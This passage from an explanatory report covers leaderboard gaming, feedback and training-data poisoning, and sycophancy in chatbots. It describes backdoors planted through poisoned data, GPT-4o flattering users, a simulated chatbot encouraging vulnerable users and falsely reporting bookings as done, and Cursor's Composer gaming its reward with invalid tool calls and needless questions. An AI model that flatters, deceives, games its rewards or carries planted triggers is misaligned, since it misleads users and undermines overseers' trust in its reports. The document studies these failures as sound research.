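MT-bench's rankings were much more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is probably because it uses 80 carefully written questions and its human judges were experts. It also compared only six models, so there were fewer closely ranked models that could swap places.

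### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A company can also rise in the rankings without interfering with votes, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena matches and found that some large developers had been doing this. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they say their experience submitting models led to the study.

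The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much chance affected the scores. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes the best of many scores still benefits from the noise.

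The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. Arena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains that are hard to reconcile: about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. Arena objects that such results depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which Singh's team chose arbitrarily.

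As a rough check, the margins between identical copies suggest a typical error of about 10 points. If 27 identical versions had errors that large, the best one's score would be about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this inflation, so Arena's figure is plausible for a model with several thousand votes. But places near the top are three points apart, so even 11 points could move a model up three or four places.

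Arena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model. That is a fair point when one version is better overall, but Singh and colleagues note that a developer often ends up with several versions that are good at different things. Private testing then favors the version that Arena's visitors like, and they may not want the same things as the model's eventual users.

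Companies with more models on the site also receive more visitor prompts and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena complained that the study put open models at only 8.8% and said the true figure was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' own figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so this part of the dispute is mostly about which models count as open.

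The team trained a model on mixtures with different shares of arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for its performance on other tasks. Arena points out that an AI judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't measure how much the model would have gained in public votes. It is still reasonable evidence that a model can get better at scoring well in an arena without getting much better at anything else.

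Arena denied favoring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. However, Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs in early 2025, and they suspect only some developers knew they could run several at once.

The team wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena instead promised to state that everyone could test multiple versions. If a company tested more than ten in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. This rule deals with lucky scores, but companies can still collect extra data and choose the version that visitors like best.

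### Defenses and their costs

By January 2025, Arena was already blocking bots, limiting how fast people could vote and looking for malicious voters. It was also adding logins and tests to check that visitors were human. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, though a careful campaign might have gone unnoticed.

Limits on voting speed barely affect ordinary visitors, and they force a campaign to use more accounts or more time. Requiring logins makes extra accounts harder to get, but it also puts off honest visitors, as it did on the hobby wikis that began requiring accounts. Voting takes less commitment than editing, so the share of honest visitors an arena loses could be quite different from what those wikis lost.

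Min and colleagues tested several ways of screening votes. Suspending people who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one crude attack, but attackers could avoid suspension by varying their votes. Comparing each person's votes with normal voting patterns caught some of the other attacks. Attackers who voted normally about a fifth of the time mostly escaped detection and lost less than 15% of their gain.

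The team also tried discarding upsets, meaning votes for a model that past results made unlikely to win. The strictest setting they tested discarded every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning. Attackers still gained six or seven places. The filter would also discard many honest votes, since a model that should win 75% of the time should still lose 25% of the time. A model that had improved would have trouble rising in the rankings, because the filter would treat many of its new wins as suspicious.

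Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for people whose votes consistently help one model, and limiting how many matches visitors can view without voting. The limit would make it harder to wait for a particular model to appear, but it could also add careless votes, because visitors with no real preference would have to choose anyway.

Arenas could also change how they add up votes. The Pacific island nation of Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and political scientists have documented both strategic voting and strategic nomination there. Nauru uses a version in which a first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on, and these strategies seem far less effective there. Fleisig and colleagues adapted this idea by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average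 model's best gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. Using the weights at full strength raised that average to 4.39 places. The new formula also reversed the order of about 3% of pairs of models.

They also propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Croatian questions couldn't dominate the ranking. They haven't tested this. It might backfire in languages that few visitors use, where each vote would count for much more than a vote in English.

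Hays and colleagues propose a way to stop companies from benefiting when they submit extra copies of their own models. Each company ranks its own models, and if the votes contradict that order, the models involved all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had listed the copy that scored 1,052 above the one that scored 1,069. Both would have received 1,052. If it had listed them the other way around, they would have kept their scores. Either way, Cohere's best score is that of the copy it listed first, so the second copy gives it no extra chance of a high score through luck.

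The method works only if companies must commit to an order of their models before they see the votes. A company that honestly misjudges its models could lose points it deserved, but in simulations the method made the overall ranking more accurate even when companies made some mistakes.

A simpler change would be to let models share a place when the votes can't separate them. Arena publishes margins of error, but in early 2026 it still gave every model a different rank. Shared places would make small campaigns less rewarding and give companies fewer clear victories to advertise. They wouldn't completely solve the problem, because Huang, Shen and colleagues found that dropping a small share of votes could also make a model lose sole first place in rankings that accounted for margins of error.

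## Planted feedback: how few dishonest ratings change a model

Rigging arena votes changes a model's place in a ranking but not the model itself. Feedback poisoning may change how the model answers everyone, because the developer trains on the false ratings.

Hillel and colleagues set out three common reasons to think an ordinary user can't do much harm with dishonest ratings, then tested them. A popular chatbot collects so many ratings that honest ones should far outnumber any one person's. Earlier research suggested that preference training mostly changes a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse, not its knowledge. And users supply only prompts and ratings, so they can't write the answers that the developer trains on.

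### What an ordinary user could change

Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM imagined an attacker with an ordinary account, who has to get the model to write a false statement before rewarding it. Getting the statement was easy even with GPT-5, a much stronger model, which produced it in 43% of attempts.

The team simulated the rest with 2,000 training examples, 200 of them planted and the others from a public preference dataset that stood in for ordinary users. It trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and checked the results on a Qwen model of similar size. Most of the tests used KTO, a training method that learns from single ratings.

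To find an upper limit, the team first put false answers directly into the training data, which no user can do. The model then chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Preference training can therefore change what a model presents as fact, and a routine test may not reveal the change.

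The imagined ordinary user had less success, especially with open-ended questions.

| What the 200 planted ratings promoted | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things, such as an animal called a "wag" | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% |

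Each multiple-choice question had only two answers, so a model that guessed would be wrong 50% of the time. This model was wrong 51% of the time, so the planted ratings had removed its preference for the truth about wags but given it little preference for the false version.

On open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots, the model went back to its original answers about wags and the stock market, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were planted. With 5,000 planted out of 10,000, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to promote, probably because the model could already write both secure and insecure code and the ratings only had to change which it favored.

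The attack was also much weaker with DPO, which learns from pairs, with rates of 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%, so the result shows only that DPO is not immune to the attack.

### An attacker who can write the answers

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) had already studied a more powerful attacker, who can add complete preference pairs to a public dataset. Their planted pairs favored answers that praised or criticized one of six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees.

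The team added 3,500 new pairs to a dataset that takes its preferences from Reddit votes, or 1% of the total, and 2,000 to a smaller dataset, or just under 5%. The team did not test false votes, but coordinated voters on Reddit could influence a model trained on such data even if its developer had never asked the public for ratings.

The team then trained a reward model on the pairs and had a language model write 32 answers to each prompt. The reward model picked the best answer, and the team trained the language model on it, then repeated the process twice more. In 18 of 24 tests, the language model mentioned the subject in the intended way increasingly often, reaching at least 10% of its answers. Praise worked best. With the smaller dataset, the final model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, whichever of the six subjects was chosen.

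The reward model still agreed with about 72% of ordinary preferences, the same as before. The language model had 11 billion parameters and belongs to an older generation, so the exact rates matter less today than the general lesson that a small share of bad data can do harm even when test scores look normal.

### Number or share

Hillel and colleagues trained a model on 100 planted examples of the false financial news and 10,000 ordinary examples, and it still chose the false headline 73% of the time. This is evidence against the dilution argument, in which training works like an election and 100 false votes can't beat 10,000 honest ones.

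They attribute this to the planted ratings all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other things. As with the gaslight trolls, only honest ratings of similar answers would counter a false claim about the stock market, so ten thousand honest ratings of recipes and homework help would not.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines methods designed to balance the preferences of different raters. It proves that with one of these methods, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result arbitrarily bad. In the example used in the proof, the rater exaggerates a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

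The best evidence that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data comes from other stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents in the training data to teach the models a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. In this case, the trigger made the models write gibberish.

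About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

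A backdoor is close to an ideal case for an attacker, because honest text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing contradicts the planted examples. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not show that any would survive all the training a commercial model goes through.

Share does matter if the aim is to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a random share ε of the text used to train small models. They measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and found that it roughly followed

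relative increase in perplexity = C × ε^a

where C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model and how long it has trained. More clean text lowers ε and reduces the damage, as the dilution argument predicts. Some attacks on preference data may also depend on share. An earlier study of preference training failed to create a backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests when less than about 5% of the data was false.

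### When clean data makes the problem worse

That 5% figure appears in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), where Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues review conflicting evidence. In their own experiments, they found that clean data can even strengthen a planted habit. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German.

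The team then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users and trained a new model. It answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With only the first set of lists, training couldn't separate the effect of the name from that of the task. The ordinary lists provided evidence that number tasks weren't linked to German, so the model learned to link German to the name instead.

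Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for how much of the planted habit a model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here *p* is the number of planted examples and *n* is the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean examples to 1 for closely matched ones. The team set the constants *a* and *c* at 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 planted examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

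The experiments used small models trained on example answers, not ratings, and the effect needed about 500 planted examples even with plenty of clean data. If the effect also occurs with ratings, a suspicious batch could seem harmless when a developer tests it on its own but cause harm when combined with the rest of the data.

### Why a bad rating spreads

A bad edit to Wikipedia's article about beetles doesn't change its article about bees, but a language model uses the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to answer every question. Feedback is useful only because a thumbs-up for one clear explanation can improve thousands of others, and false ratings affect other answers in the same way.

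Some of Baumgärtner and colleagues' models mentioned the promoted subject in nearly every answer, even when the question was unrelated. Clarke and colleagues trained a model to give outdated bird names to one user and current names to others. When a prompt contained that user's name, the model often answered general questions as if it were the 19th century.

Honest ratings can also have unexpected effects. Nie and colleagues found that the balance of positive and negative ratings varied greatly between uses of Meta's chatbot, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore score well by recognizing the type of conversation instead of judging the answer.

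A developer has no record, like a Wikipedia page history, of what a false rating has changed, and has to guess which prompts to test. The changes don't spread to everything, though, since the false claims about wags mostly didn't carry over from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones.

### Poison at more than one stage

The effect of false ratings also depends on how the developer uses them. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted backdoors in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models learned first from example answers and then from preferences.

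With DPO, falsifying 2% of the preference pairs was enough to make the smallest model comply with every harmful test request that contained the trigger. With a separate reward model, falsifying even 5% of the pairs had little effect by itself, but it worked when the team had also poisoned 2% of the earlier examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

Training on clean preferences almost completely switched off backdoors from the earlier stage, which is partly reassuring. But Sanderson and colleagues argue that the backdoors were still there and that false preferences could reactivate them. Someone who tested each stage separately could conclude that both were safe.

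Baumgärtner and colleagues similarly found that a reward model can only reward answers that the language model already writes, and that a reward model trained without planted data rarely selected planted answers until they made up most of the answers. They suggest training the language model and the reward model on data from different sources. Meta uses thumbs-up predictions as one score among several instead of as a direct training target, which may also give some protection.

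### From simulations to real chatbots

None of these teams attacked the feedback system of a deployed chatbot, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. Their simulation trained on all two hundred ratings promoting the same claim. Because those ratings would look alike, Meta's filter for near-duplicate prompts might remove many of them, and a filter like those tested for BlenderBot 3 might catch the account that submitted them.

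The 2026 studies tested different attacks from the one by Hillel and colleagues, so the evidence that dishonest ratings from ordinary users can change a model still comes largely from one team's work with two small models. That evidence is strongest for insecure code, where the effect appeared in open-ended answers. For false facts, the team found a real weakness but has not yet shown a practical way to make a chatbot repeat a lie.

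### Finding planted feedback or limiting its effect

Reading the data may not help much, because planted answers can be very similar to honest ones. Another approach is to trace a suspicious behavior back to the examples that influenced it most. *f-INE* (2025) describes a tracing method tested on planted instructions that made a model more negative about Joe Biden. The 20% of the data that the method ranked as most influential contained over 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for an older method. A reviewer would still have to notice the bias first and then check a fifth of the data.

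*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes watching for unusual rating patterns, such as a 400% jump in five-star ratings from one region. Such monitoring could expose a clumsy brigade, but a few hundred planted ratings might not stand out on a service with millions of users.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the preference pairs that could do the most damage if someone had reversed them, without trying to identify which ratings are false. The pairs they remove are those whose two answers differ most, according to a numerical description of each answer. Reversing a preference doesn't change this difference, so an attacker can't hide a pair from the filter by reversing it.

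They tested the method on 160,000 pairs from Reddit after reversing 30% of the preferences. When the reversed pairs were the most damaging ones, using the method reduced the model's divergence from a cleanly trained version, from 0.155 to 0.018. It helped much less against a targeted attack from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), where removing pairs reduced the divergence by only 9% compared with simply keeping the model close to its starting point.

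Both attacks reverse existing preferences, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do to other people's ratings. The main tests also used a much simpler model than a chatbot. To use the defense, the developer has to guess the maximum number of false preferences, then discard that many pairs, including honest ones. Yang and colleagues found that when few preferences were false, the defense could do more harm than the attack.

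## ChatGPT in April 2025: a model trained on ratings from honest users

The planted-feedback studies took place in laboratories. The best-documented case of user ratings harming a widely used chatbot involved no trolls. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-4o. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

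### What OpenAI changed

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Another change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check."

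In a hypothetical example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.71, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the primary reward.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought that several of the changes might have contributed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a firmer explanation: OpenAI's teams blamed the training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither account describes a test in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new ratings, so it isn't certain how much of the flattery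 the ratings caused.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good. In the A/B test, users preferred the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But that test measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged it.

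According to OpenAI, some of the people who tested the model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI put more trust in the users who had tried the model, and released it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call."

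The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential." Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

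OpenAI couldn't undo a single bad change the way a Wikipedia editor can with a revert, so it replaced the whole model with a version from late March called GG. GG had flaws too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in math, science and coding.

### Why people reward agreement

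On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel they had, and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. When someone asks a chatbot the same question, they rate the answer themselves, even though they have a stake in it. They usually rate it right away, before they have apologized, quit their job or found out that the advice was wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight turns, those with the sycophantic version felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a related experiment with written scenarios, sycophantic answers swayed people's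 judgment about as much in a neutral tone as in a warm one, with no significant difference between the two, so making the language less gushing probably wouldn't fix the problem.

These were single conversations, and the team measured people's intentions, not their actions. But user ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggest a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might distort someone's beliefs or take over decisions that depended on the person's own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations might have severely distorted beliefs. In the feedback data, though, users gave a thumbs-up unusually often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms. The researchers acknowledge that some of these users may simply have wanted to be told what to do.

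### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In a simplified version of their result, where all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × g)

Here *g* is how much more reward agreeing answers get than corrections, and β is how hard training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, which gives a *g* of about 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry formula. After training, the model will agree 29% of the time if β is 1, and 65% of the time if β is 4. If raters prefer corrections, *g* is negative and the same training makes the model agree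 less.

The team tested how often *g* is positive in practice, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses produced more sycophancy on those questions and less on the others, as the theory predicts.

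Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people tend to favor whatever matches their own beliefs. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is this kind of rating. They didn't test the idea, but a simple precaution would be to have somebody else rate a sample of the same answers.

### Flattery and padding in preference models

That somebody else should probably not be another language model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then compared which versions people and models chose. People chose the more flattering version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

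The team also tested four reward models, which scored flattering answers higher about as often as people chose them, but not always on the same questions. The models' preferences differed from those of the majority of human judges in 39.4% of comparisons across all five features, and in more than half of the comparisons for jargon and vagueness.

The likely source is a small imbalance in the training data. For example, when only one of two answers used jargon, labelers chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality, even though people comparing otherwise similar answers don't prefer more of it. Training the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced the disagreement to 32.5%, but most of it remained.

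### Sycophancy before any ratings

Models can also be sycophantic before anybody's preferences enter the training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from example answers. Training on preferences then raised it in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest single increase after that was in OLMo 3, where the share of answers that echoed the user's opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

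Part of the difficulty is measuring sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting how often a model changes its answer under pressure mixes up how persuasive the pressure was with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. One of the three measures Yang and colleagues used is a count of this kind.

Their results fit the theory better than the title suggests. If reward models score corrections higher on most questions, preference training should often leave sycophancy unchanged or reduce it. The study is good evidence that removing thumbs ratings from a chatbot's own users wouldn't produce a frank model. It is weak evidence that adding them is safe, because it didn't test what happens when a developer does so, as OpenAI did.

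### What Meta gained from Love reactions

Meta's experiment with Love reactions comes closest to a controlled version of the GPT-4o update, because the team trained otherwise identical models with different weights on user approval. With the heavier weight, the model said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. The lighter weight raised Love reactions by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by about 4%, a far smaller drop than the heavier weight caused. With the lighter weight, "bye" still became nearly three times as common, but the team saw no repeated goodbyes.

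The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but they were small in absolute terms. Even the 28% rise under the heavier weight only took Love reactions from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Yet the training changed the tone of answers to everyone, including the vast majority who never react.

Han and colleagues found that the reward model trained on these reactions was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, since users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team kept nearly all of it, including hostile examples, and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

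The coding product Cursor has also had trouble with this kind of reward hacking. Giving predicted hearts less weight limits the problem but doesn't remove the incentive. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. A useless answer could then no longer make up for it by being charming, as it can when a developer adds the scores together.

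### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Meta's averages could hide a model that treats a few people very differently from the rest. Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation how this could happen. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model with KTO on ratings from users simulated by language models.

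In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. A minority, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated it highly when it encouraged them. Even when they were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The other 98% of users couldn't outvote them because the model could distinguish the two groups by their prompts and earn good ratings from both. The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a vulnerable person's self-description, except that it can arise without anyone planting it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

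In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking software returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. The team then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began to talk people out of traveling. Mixing in standard safety data didn't help much with the therapy problem either, even when it made up 75% of the total, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

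The study involved no real people, and its gullible users were unusually easy to identify, although Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible. The study shows that this kind of training can lead a model to single out vulnerable people, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a commercial chatbot.

### The case for user ratings

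Developers still have good reasons to listen to users. Paid annotators apply rules that researchers wrote and can only guess what someone needed from an answer. OpenAI also defends the signal it had misused, saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." That is plausible, but the problem may be the user's expectations. Crowdworkers approved about half of the BlenderBot 3 replies that users had marked as nonsensical. It is therefore better to use complaints to pick out answers for review than to train against those answers automatically.

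Users also exposed the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. People liked the model in the A/B test but then mocked it in public. The loudest critics may have had unusual tastes, but they also posted screenshots and compared them, which a thumbs-up button doesn't let people do. It is easier to see through flattery when the chatbot is flattering somebody else.

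Users don't all want the same thing, though. When OpenAI later released a less validating model, GPT-5, some people complained that it was cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend.

### What OpenAI did afterward

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B results looked good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). A model trained this way might partly learn to get better scores without becoming less sycophantic, so the results from real conversations are more reassuring. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for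 paying ones.

OpenAI kept learning from users. The software that chose which GPT-5 model would answer a question continued to train on how often people preferred its responses and when they switched models. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but does not explain how the company used ratings in training after the change. It adds that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

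Return visits take longer to collect than a thumbs-up, but they may be biased in the same way. HH had also done well on daily return visits. Meta found that new users who gave more Love reactions were more likely to still be using its assistant in their second week, and the people in the conflict experiment wanted to go back to the chatbot that had misled them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

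## Constant retraining on users: Cursor's coding model and a year of simulated updates

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, but a developer that updates its model several times a day has much less time to notice a fault. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, can release a new version of its model Composer every five hours. Composer writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions.

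### How Cursor turns use into rewards

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor's software records how programmers respond to Composer's work and converts the responses into rewards. Cursor then updates the model by reinforcement learning and tests the new version. If it isn't noticeably worse, Cursor releases it and uses people's reactions to it in the next cycle.

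Cursor retrains quickly because this kind of training works best on the current model's own actions. Training on users' reactions to an older version makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Meta's preference data lost much of its value within a month for a similar reason.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the programmer's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error. The measures are probably also close to what the training rewarded, which is a weakness of OpenAI's A/B test too. But programmers have to keep working with the edits they accept, so a kept edit is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up.

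### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer does much of its work through tool calls, which are commands such as reading a file or running a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure was then not penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

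Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began asking for clarification instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no reason to stop. Edits became much rarer until Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

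An earlier Cursor system shows why doing nothing can pay. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

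A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 20% chance loses 0.05, so the model does better by showing nothing.

Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer suggestions, because bad ones distract people. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about the same number of suggestions with fewer interruptions. Composer probably benefited in a similar way from asking questions instead of writing code, but its users were waiting for the code.

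### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues say that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving," so each attempt to cheat serves as a kind of bug report.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then try tricks to get a better reward. Training on real use avoids that problem. Programmers are also unusually good judges of a model's output, since they can run the code.

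Cursor's own examples are weaker support. Cursor found the needless questions through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't credit users with finding either fault. Cursor was also throwing away the examples that would have revealed the broken tool calls. Monitoring also works without real users. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), staff watching the model train in simulated sessions noticed it leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and added rewards to correct such habits.

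The claim also depends, as Jackson and colleagues say, on the reward being one that "truly captures what users want." Reward hacking happens when it doesn't, and users can reward a fault themselves, as ChatGPT users did with flattery. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and many bugs take longer to appear. Real users therefore make it harder to hide cheating that gets in their way, but not cheating that they like or can't see yet.

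### A year of nightly lessons

Cursor has engineers who can repair the reward when something goes wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning without such engineers, using simulated users and 127 runs of up to a year. The models were versions of Qwen with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and every night the software trained the model to imitate those attempts and some from earlier nights.

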